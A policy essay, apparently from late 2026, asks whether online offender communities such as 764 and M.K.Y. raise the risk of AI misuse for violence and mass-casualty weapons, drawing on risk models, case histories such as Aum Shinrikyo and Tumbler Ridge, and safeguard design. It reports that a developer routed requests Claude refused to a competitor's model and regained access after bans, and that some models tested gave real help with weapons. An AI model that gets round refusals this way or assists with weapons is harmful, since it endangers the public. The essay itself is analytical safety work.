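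This is a warning about what could happen. Yeo says there is currently no evidence that anyone has organised the use of chatbots for radicalisation. Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, talked to a chatbot that another user had set up as an Islamic State commander, and it tried to recruit him. The experiment, described by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, showed only that the idea isn't far-fetched, and Hall was careful not to suggest that the threat had already materialised. Agents would have to open social media accounts, avoid detection and make a convincing first approach to a stranger, which is harder than answering someone who has chosen to talk to a chatbot.

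The private group at the end of this process could be fake, although Yeo doesn't suggest this. If several of the people who told the 14-year-old in Borås to find a human target had been AI agents run by one person, he might not have noticed. A lone recruiter could then supply much of the pressure and approval that normally requires a community. Secrets would also be less likely to leak from a fake group than from a real one, just as they are when a chatbot replaces human helpers, but a fake group couldn't make a recruit famous.

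## Whether the argument reaches mass-casualty weapons

Most of the evidence for the community argument comes from crimes that a teenager could commit in an evening. AI developers' frameworks focus mainly on weapons that could kill thousands of people, which take months of careful work to build. If online communities don't affect who builds these weapons, developers can reasonably leave communities out of their weapons assessments, even if communities matter a great deal for extortion and fraud.

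### Slow work and impatient groups

Righetti estimates how long people who wanted to cause an epidemic would keep working at it. He bases the estimate on past bomb plots and biological crimes and on a survey of experts and forecasters, and uses how long people stick to diets and gym memberships as a rough check. Of the people who work at it for one month, Righetti expects about a third to last three months and 8% to last a year.

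According to the survey, among science and engineering graduates trying to make a virus without AI, the few who work for at least a year account for 63% of expected successes. A community that admires whoever posted the latest recording would probably struggle to keep anyone working on a project for a year with nothing to show.

Groups also have trouble keeping secrets, as the earlier calculation suggested. Righetti cites a study of American terrorism in which lone attackers averaged 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, while groups averaged 370. It is unclear how much illegal work the lone attackers did in that time, but a slow project suits them better than it suits groups. Most members of the Com are also too young to have scientific training, and few would have the $10,000 that Righetti treats as the minimum cost of equipment.

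*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) summarises a database of 593 cases between 1990 and 2024 in which violent groups or individuals used or pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Formal organisations were responsible for 64% of the cases, individuals for 14% and small independent cells for 8%. Right-wing extremists, the category closest to the neo-Nazi networks that overlap with the Com, account for 22 cases, only two of which led to an attack. The yearly number of cases has generally fallen since about 2000. Binder relies entirely on public sources, so plots that police stopped without publicity are missing.

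People who want to kill many strangers also have easier ways to do it. Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in 2026, notes that Omar Mateen killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016 with guns and no training from a terrorist group. Someone who wants admiration for a high death toll has little reason to spend a year on a weapon that will probably fail.

### Aum Shinrikyo

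According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme of any non-state group. The cult began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Righetti estimates that it spent roughly $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

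Between 1990 and 1993, the cult released large quantities of material that it hoped would poison people with botulinum toxin or infect them with anthrax. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful strain of either bacterium, and that it would probably have failed at a later step if it had. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided instead that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

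Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. On March 20, 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, though some counts give 14 deaths. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) draws on interviews with members of the cult, some of them on death row. Danzig explained the difference by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

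Aum's path to mass murder supports part of the community argument. In 1988 the cult covered up an accidental death. The next year members killed a man who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer, his wife and their one-year-old son. Bleek argues that the earlier crimes lowered the inner circle's inhibitions and made it hard to back out, much as filmed offences tie recruits to the Com. A group can therefore draw people into attempting mass killing when they might never have tried it alone.

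Unlike a peer network, Aum had a leader whom members obeyed, about two dozen properties and adults with scientific training. Only about a dozen people carried out the attacks, and many of those who staffed the weapons facilities probably didn't know what the facilities were for. That is how an organisation of 10,000 kept its weapons programme secret, and a chat group without a hierarchy would find it hard to do the same. The cult was also lucky that when neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell from one of its buildings, nobody tested the samples the police took until after the sarin attack.

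The table gives a rough judgement of which of Aum's difficulties an AI model or a group of online peers could ease today.

| What held Aum back | Help from AI | Help from online peers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in laboratory knowledge | Substantial, through explanations and troubleshooting | Little, unless a member is a trained scientist |
| Lack of hands-on skill | Some, but the user still has to do the work | Little, unless a skilled member helps in person |
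| Failure to get the right material | Advice only | Considerable if a member has access, otherwise none |
| Poor planning of attacks | Probably substantial | Some, but every adviser learns of the plan |
| A leader with a short attention span | Little | Probably none, and they might make it worse |

AI has already passed most specialists in laboratory knowledge. *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* (Ben_N, 2026) cites Transformer's report that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments, and that a version of the later GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert tested. Applying that knowledge successfully is harder. In a trial published in early 2026, the non-profit Active Site asked 153 novices to carry out biology tasks in a laboratory, some with a model from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Between 5% and 7% of each group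 completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is a poor guide to what novices could do now.

Planning may be the more worrying kind of AI help, because it needs no laboratory. Transformer says that Aum's Tokyo attack could have killed hundreds of people, and potentially thousands, if the cult had followed its original plan for releasing the sarin, and that today's models are already good at some kinds of logistics. With help from such models, Aum might have been much more dangerous. But this is mainly a reason to worry about organised teams with money and scientists, which Anthropic's higher threshold already covers.

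### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The FBI eventually held Bruce Ivins solely responsible. Ivins was a biological weapons researcher for the US government with access to secure laboratories. Righetti more cautiously calls him the suspect.

If the FBI is right, one person with training and access did what a cult with 10,000 members could not, and needed no helpers or audience. Binder's database shows a similar pattern. Sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely rare in it and appears only in criminal cases involving insiders.

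Such insiders are rare because few people with the necessary skills have a motive to attack. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet hardly any of the recipients ever attack anyone. Nihilistic chat groups have plenty of members who say they want mass death but very few who could cause it. These members could get some of the missing skill from AI, or find a skilled person through the community.

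### Groups with no reason to hold back

Most terrorists have a reason not to start an epidemic, because it could kill the people they claim to fight for. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. A group that values suffering for its own sake has no such people to protect. ISD's *Terror without ideology* defines nihilistic violence as driven by hatred of humanity rather than ideology, and links two online subcultures of this kind to at least four school shooters and five disrupted plots. All nine cases involved schools and ordinary weapons, so having no reason to limit casualties has not yet led members to unusual methods.

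The best-documented interest in mass-casualty weapons comes from the Maniac Murder Cult, or M.K.Y., a neo-Nazi network that began in Ukraine and has links to 764. According to a 2024 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, recruits have to commit an offence and record it, and the accepted offences include "bioterrorism", murder, hacking and putting up stickers. Members earn "murder points", which determine their rank. Mikhail Chkhikvishvili, the network's self-described leader, allegedly tried to recruit people with expertise in chemical or biological weapons through its Telegram channels, and he seems to have seen mass-casualty attacks as the network's next step.

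Chkhikvishvili's own plot was much cruder. He wanted an accomplice dressed as Santa Claus to hand out poisoned sweets to children from ethnic minorities in New York on New Year's Eve 2023, and he sent instructions for making poison to the accomplice, who was an undercover agent. He pleaded guilty in November 2025, according to Global Democracy Coalition's *Manuals Of Destruction*. The network's actual violence was mainly beatings, stabbings, assaults and arson, and the article describes no recruit who qualified by making a biological weapon.

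M.K.Y. shows that a community like this can want weapons of mass killing, include them on its list of rewarded acts and look for the skills it lacks. It also shows why the search may fail, since asking for weapons experts in a chat channel could attract an undercover agent. M.K.Y. members were supposed to speak only to the leader or his deputies and keep their status secret, but these rules conflicted with the demand that everybody film their crimes.

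Other extremists have shown interest in mass-casualty weapons without getting much further. Anders Breivik's manifesto recommended anthrax, but Bleek knows of no evidence that he ever had any. Righetti cites research that found online communities discussing the use of pathogens and accepting that this would also kill people they had nothing against. The Palm Springs bomber used a car bomb, although his belief that people should not have children could in principle justify killing on any scale.

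Knowledge of how to use AI for attacks would be comparatively easy to spread. According to Bergen, 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich that they had turned to AI for help with designing explosives and planning attacks. Trainers from Islamic State had taught the group's militants face to face. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction, but it goes well beyond propaganda. Bergen also describes tests of 27 AI models by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, in which about a third gave real help with making a weapon of mass destruction or planning an attack with one. Only one member of a chat group would need to find out which models help, and could then tell the others.

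### How many people would try

Righetti's model covers attacks by one to five people, so it excludes groups like Aum, and it counts an epidemic only if more than 10,000 people die. In simplified form, it calculates:

yearly chance of an epidemic = people × share able to do it × share who try that year × chance that the virus spreads

The model does this separately for three groups of people who could afford the equipment. In the table, the share able to do it combines Righetti's central estimates for making a virus and for overcoming practical obstacles, such as avoiding detection. The AI scenario assumes that a future AI model enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus in a three-month laboratory trial and also helps with planning, and that nobody has added further safeguards.

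| Group | People | Able, without AI | Able, with AI | Would try each year, without AI | Would try each year, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 13% | 27% | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.26% | 2.9% | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.026% | 0.26% | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |

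Righetti estimates that AI would raise the number of people able to carry out such an attack from about 89,000 to 981,000. In this estimate, a released virus has a 20% chance of spreading widely. With AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Risk grows by a smaller factor than the number of capable people because few of the newly capable are biologists, and Righetti assumes that non-biologists are less likely to try.

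Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimates were slightly lower, at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. These estimates are extremely uncertain, and Righetti's own range for the AI scenario is 0.15% to about 13%.

People's willingness to try is among the hardest parts to estimate. Past cases involving biological agents suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. Righetti compares this with plots to assassinate American presidents, which suggest about 0.1 per million people. Public records may also miss many cases. They show about one ricin case every three years in the United States, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use the poison.

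For the AI scenario, Righetti assumes that willingness to attack doubles among everyone except biologists. Multiplying the central estimates then gives a yearly risk of about 1.1%, compared with 0.7% if willingness stays the same. The model therefore already includes the possibility that AI creates new attackers. It doesn't include a separate effect of peers, although Righetti warns that terrorism comes in waves and that one widely reported attack could inspire others.

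By the same figures, a community would have to prompt about 20 additional serious attempts a year by people without a science degree to double the risk of an epidemic in the AI scenario. One additional attempt a year by a biologist with a doctorate would raise the risk about sixfold, because the biologist is roughly 100 times as likely to succeed as someone without a science degree. Without AI, the biologist is about 500 times as likely to succeed.

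Twenty serious attempts a year is far above the historical rate, since Righetti counts only about two cases in the past 30 years in which a science graduate might plausibly have tried to cause an epidemic. Teenagers in a chat group would also have less money than Righetti assumes, and probably less patience. For this kind of weapon, a community is therefore more dangerous as a way to find or persuade one skilled person than as a crowd of unskilled volunteers. AI narrows the gap between the two but is still far from closing it in this scenario.

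### The scientists Anthropic found

The biological misuse that Anthropic described in September 2026 was very different from M.K.Y. All five cases involved working scientists in places where the company doesn't offer its services. In one case, a grant application proposed work that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, to be done at a military research institute. Another researcher planned experiments on bird flu over several weeks, and a third had Claude draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The other two researchers studied venoms and toxins for state-supported programmes.

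Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and such research can also lead to vaccines and medicines. Anthropic estimates that Claude mainly gave the bird flu researcher clerical help with data analysis and study design, because its safeguards had limited the work to its weakest models.

None of the five cases came from an online community of offenders, as far as Anthropic's account shows, but two involved services that shared access to Claude among many customers. One served dozens of life-science researchers, and its developer built a way to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. A test of one researcher using Claude would have recorded a refusal, even though a customer of this service might have received an answer from the other model. As with Storm-2139,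 one person's workaround reached many others, with no sign that they encouraged one another.

These cases can't rule out attempts by violent communities. Anthropic chose them as illustrations, and its later search of 30 days of activity for similar work covered users associated with adversarial state institutions. That search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search for members of nihilistic groups asking about pathogens would better test the community argument.

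### Which catastrophes are within reach

The argument applies most clearly to mass killing with guns, vehicles and simple explosives. These attacks need little skill or time, later attackers model themselves on earlier ones, and in a few cases an audience encouraged the attacker beforehand. Mateen killed 49 people, one fewer than the 50 deaths that OpenAI's governance framework uses as one of its thresholds, so an attack of this kind can approach the lower end of what developers call catastrophic.

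The part of the argument about shared tools applies to very damaging cyberattacks, but there is little evidence on applause. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who broke into an energy company claimed they could remotely control electric-car chargers in customers' homes. People disagree about how bad such attacks could get, and Ben_N doubts that cyberattacks alone could cause a true catastrophe.

Chemical attacks are a middle case. A small group with one trained chemist could do a lot of harm, and M.K.Y.'s leader was at least looking for such a person. These networks might well attempt a crude poisoning. Killing thousands would take planning and discipline closer to Aum's, and probably a better organisation than Aum was.

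The argument barely applies to secret state programmes, whose scientists are paid and ordered to do the work. It is also weak for epidemics caused by small groups, as long as success depends on rare skills and a year of quiet work. That could change if AI lets untrained people do the work in weeks. The risk would then depend much more than it does now on how many people are willing to try, and online communities might be able to increase that number.

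## How tests and safeguards could account for groups

Communities seem to matter a good deal for fraud, extortion and school shootings but much less for epidemics, so AI developers don't need to rebuild all their assessments around communities. They could add one kind of trial, stop treating the number of attackers as fixed, and look for links between accounts. All three changes would take time and money, and the third would also mean watching people who have done nothing wrong.

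### A trial with teams and peers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Active Site have all compared people who had AI with people who didn't, but none of them has reported separate results for individuals and teams in its main trials.

A trial to fill this gap could randomly assign people to six conditions. Some participants would work alone, some in teams of four, and some alone but with a chat channel where they could question people who had done the task before. In each arrangement, half of the individuals or teams would have an AI model. Everyone would have internet access.

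The table gives invented success rates for the four conditions that show whether AI replaces peers' help or adds to it.

| Condition | If AI replaces peers' help | If AI adds to peers' help |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 10% | 10% |
| Alone, with AI | 30% | 30% |
| Experienced peers, no AI | 30% | 30% |
| Experienced peers, with AI | 35% | 70% |

In both columns, AI adds 20 percentage points for people working alone. For people who can ask experienced peers, it adds five points in one column and 40 in the other. The first three rows are identical, so a trial that didn't test AI and peers together would show that they are equally useful but not whether one makes the other unnecessary. The task also has to be hard, because if 95% of people succeeded with peers alone, AI could add at most five points and would look like a mere replacement for peers.

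Researchers should compare each four-person team with the best result from four randomly chosen individuals, because four people have more chances to succeed than one. If each person has a 10% chance alone, there is a 34% chance that at least one of four people working separately will succeed. A team that succeeds 34% of the time has therefore gained nothing by cooperating.

They should also count teams, not people, when they work out how large the trial has to be. A team that hands in one piece of work provides one result, however many members it has. Even if researchers score members separately, teammates' scores will tend to resemble one another. The usual correction is

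effective sample = people ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the size of each team and ρ is the correlation between teammates' scores. With 160 people in teams of four and a correlation of 0.5, the trial has the statistical weight of 64 independent people. With a correlation of 1, it has the weight of 40, which is the number of teams. The same problem arises in the peer conditions if one talkative adviser answers everybody's questions.

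A trial would need about 140 results per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the pattern in the right-hand column. Six conditions would require about 1,700 people, two thirds of them in teams. Active Site's trial, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), had 153 participants and ran for 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. Nobody is likely to pay for a trial ten times as large on that schedule, so a group trial would need a task that fits into a weekend. Grading the work instead of recording only success or failure would reduce the number of people needed.

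Building a small weather station from a kit would be a suitable harmless task. Participants would assemble the sensors, write the software, find a fault the organisers had planted, and produce readings that match a reference instrument. Some of these steps are easy to explain in text and others need practice, so AI and peers could plausibly help with different ones. A hacking exercise on the organisers' own computers would resemble cybercrime more closely, but it would teach participants some of the skills used in cybercrime.

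Researchers should record whether participants' questions to their peers are about the task or about how to use the AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the models often did better on their own than the novices using them. A peer who knew what to ask the model could help a novice close that gap without knowing any biology, and a trial that tests people individually would not detect this effect.

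The trial could also measure persistence if researchers paid everybody the same and let them stop whenever they liked. Ranking a randomly chosen half of the teams on a public leaderboard would test whether status keeps people working. No ethical trial could show whether status makes anyone willing to hurt somebody.

### Letting the number of attackers change

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, raises part of this problem in its report on cyber risks. It lists as an open question how to define "cumulative" uplift, where a model helps a whole population of novices instead of helping one attacker cause a disaster.

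A developer could start by separating the people a new model draws in directly from those who copy them. If each person who tries prompts r others to try, on average, then

total new attackers = people drawn in directly ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose a model draws in ten people directly. If r is 0.5, the total is 20, and if r is 0.8, it is 50. If r reaches 1, the total keeps growing until the community runs out of willing people. For a secret weapons project, r is probably close to zero because nobody sees the attempt, so the formula gives roughly the fixed number that developers already assume. For account theft in a chat group where members boast, r could be much higher. Developers should use a range of values for r because small errors in it can change the total a lot.

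The best data would come from comparing the weeks before and after a model's release. Developers could count the accounts they ban for a particular crime, researchers could count forum posts describing successful use, and police could count victims' reports. If the model came out earlier in some countries than in others, the later countries would provide a comparison. A developer could also write down its forecast before the release, so that it couldn't explain away an unexpected result.

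When a company gets better at detecting crime, the additional cases it finds can look like a rise in crime. The company could reduce this problem by running its newest detection system on its older records, although privacy rules limit how long it can keep them.

Official counts are a poor substitute. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 in the first half of 2026. These figures measure how often officials ask for data. Publicity after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026 could have led officials to ask more often even if no more users were planning violence.

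### From one account to a community

Companies mostly judge one user at a time. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account, and trained reviewers then read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. If they find a serious violation, OpenAI may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Guru and colleagues use a risk score for cyber misuse that combines a user's activity across Anthropic's chatbot, its coding tool and direct access to its models. But no component of the score explicitly covers the user's links to other people.

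AI companies already link different people's accounts when they investigate organised operations. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts connected with romance scams and influence operations, some of which combined ChatGPT with social media accounts. Anthropic likewise treated suspected ShinyHunters affiliates as one operation although they used separate tools. These links are fairly safe to act on because the accounts shared a criminal purpose, whereas membership of the same chat group is much weaker evidence.

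Sharing signals between companies could help when a user banned by one moves to another. Anthropic says it regularly shares technical indicators and findings with partners in government and industry. Sharing works best for things the recipient can check, such as a malicious web address. It also works for known abuse images, because a company can compare a file's digital fingerprint with a list. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company uses this method, called hash-matching. A conversation about violence has no such fingerprint. If companies shared the names of people they merely suspected, one reviewer's mistake could shut an innocent person out of every major service.

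Monitoring for sudden increases in a type of misuse requires the least information about individuals. Requests for Grok to undress people rose during December 2025, before the surge that began on December 31. A daily count of these requests could have warned xAI without identifying anyone. Anthropic's contractors search private online spaces for jailbreaks, which is more intrusive, but they are looking for working methods, not people to report.

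### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that about two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then banned it and also considered a referral to the police, but they found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the standard for a referral.

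The Wall Street Journal reported that she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days and that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Thirty lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators judged her a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI calls it "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part, and denies that public relations played any role. No court has yet settled who made the decision.

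OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but it found Van Rootselaar's second ChatGPT account only after her name became public. Media reports in September 2026 suggested that ChatGPT had coached her (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). If the reports are right, OpenAI missed this coaching as well as a warning.

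O'Leary's letter says OpenAI has made its referral standard more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon or a time. OpenAI would have reported the June account under the new standard. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April, as Fortune (2026) reported.

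The letter dates some of the changes to "several months ago", and Global News asked OpenAI exactly when they took effect but got no answer. If the reporting standard changed before the shooting, rechecking recent bans for violence might have led OpenAI to report her in time. Any company that relaxes its reporting standard could likewise recheck the previous year's bans.

The case is good evidence for linking accounts that belong to the same person, but weak evidence for monitoring communities. This is because OpenAI's letter describes a decision about one account and mentions no online group, and the company already had a reason to worry about the user without knowing whom she talked to. Researchers have, however, used a model of the True Crime Community to interpret the attack.

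### When to tell the police

OpenAI still says it notifies the police when conversations show an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Requiring a credible risk is sensible, but requiring an imminent one doesn't suit this case, because the attack was eight months away. A company could keep the imminence test for emergency calls and send less urgent cases to people trained to assess threats, who could talk to the user's family or school.

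Such a rule would produce many false alarms. Suppose 2,000 banned users a year have written about violence roughly as Van Rootselaar did, and one of them will attack somebody. If the company reports them all, the police would have to deal with 1,999 people who were never going to attack anyone. That may be acceptable if most of them get a phone call or a visit from a counsellor. It would be much worse if armed officers came to the door, which is what members of the Com try to cause when they make false emergency calls. Nobody knows how often an early visit would prevent an attack.

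The law professor Geist (2026) argues that companies should first have to publish their standards for reporting users, along with yearly totals of what they disclose to the police. If the standards turn out too strict, the government could then help write uniform ones. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator whom Bond interviewed, would go further and require companies to report violent threats.

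Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026) is closer to Geist's position. If a user says they intend to kill or seriously hurt someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct them to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would have to publish their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police and how many times they did so. As introduced, the bill doesn't require chatbot companies to notify the police, although later regulations could add measures for such emergencies. The bill was still in committee in early December 2026, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

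Critics worry that it would still lead to too much reporting. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions* argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. The worry is reasonable, but the pressure would be indirect because the bill as introduced sets no penalty for failing to report a user. Publishing the totals would at least show whether companies were reporting far more people than before.

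### What monitoring groups would cost

False alarms multiply when a company screens a whole community for attackers. Suppose an online fandom has 10,000 members, ten of whom are planning violence. A detection system that catches nine of those ten but wrongly flags 1% of the other members would flag about 109 people, only 8% of whom are dangerous. If reviewers then looked at 20 contacts of each flagged person, they could read the conversations of more than 2,000 people, nearly all of them harmless.

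Links between accounts can also reduce false alarms if a company uses them to confirm a suspicion rather than to create one. If reviewers required a second, independent warning sign as accurate as the first, they would flag about eight dangerous people and one harmless one. But signs within a community are rarely independent. In a fandom devoted to mass killers, thousands of people may use the same slogans, so a second slogan adds little evidence to the first. A direct threat or an attempt to buy a weapon would add much more.

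Guilt by association is also a particular problem for minors, because some members of groups like 764 are victims forced to offend. A company that banned every account connected with an extortion ring might cut off a 13-year-old along with the people blackmailing her. If it reported her as a suspect, she might be too frightened to ask for help. Reviewers could reduce this harm by sending cases involving children to child-protection specialists first, but they can't always tell who is a child or who is acting under threat.

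Monitoring may also drive people to open-weight models, which they can run without any company seeing what they ask. Cybercrime forum users who switched had to put up with weaker models, but this will matter less as open-weight models improve. Bans also stop a company from seeing what a dangerous user is doing, without making the person less dangerous. OpenAI's ban cut Van Rootselaar off from one account, but it also meant that the company's best warning about her came eight months before the attack.

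The system would reduce users' privacy even if it made no mistakes. People ask chatbots about violent thoughts, abuse and crimes against them partly because they expect nobody else to read the answers. If they believed that joining the wrong chat group would open their conversations to reviewers, some would stop asking, including people a crisis line could have helped. Counting sudden increases in a type of request avoids most of this harm, so companies have good reason to start with it.

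### Protecting children and moderating platforms

Some extremism researchers would put most of the effort into reaching potential offenders before a crisis. In HSToday's *The Novel Threat of Nihilistic Violent Extremism Online*, Cooter, Kriner and Kurtz-Glovas argue that technology companies should do this by working with people who already try to prevent violence, such as teachers, counsellors and psychologists. They report that platforms' safety teams are moving away from lists of banned ideologies and towards rules about behaviour. Such rules are better suited to dealing with groups like 764, which have no consistent ideology but do groom children and demand proof of crimes.

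The researchers also point out that one such group can break many rules, so several teams at a company may each see only part of its activity. They recommend giving one person authority across those teams, extending cooperation to the whole industry, and paying outside experts to look for weaknesses. AI could help by flagging material for human reviewers and sparing them some of the most disturbing content.

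For 764, this view is probably right. Recruiters find children in games and support groups, and people, not chatbots, told the boy in Borås that slashing tyres wasn't enough. A better AI safeguard would not have helped him, but closing the chat group might have. The Canadian minister responsible for Bill C-34 has said he is interested in extending it to large gaming platforms such as Roblox, where some of this recruitment happens. The bill would bar people under 16 from large social media services until a regulator approved each service's safety plan. That would cover many of the Com's victims, whose median age was 13, but it could push some of them towards places with less moderation.

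However, there is little evidence that prevention works. Cooter and colleagues acknowledge that few of the newer programmes have shown results beyond small test samples, and that researchers have rarely run rigorous trials of online campaigns against extremist recruitment. Some useful services are also outside a platform regulator's control. MediaPolicy.ca reports that a doctor from a Toronto children's hospital asked the committee for more mental health care and education about life online, which are both mainly the responsibility of Canada's provinces.

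Changing an AI system reduces abuse more when the system itself makes the abuse easy. X's restrictions on Grok sharply reduced abusive images on the platform without anyone having to identify a community or counsel users.
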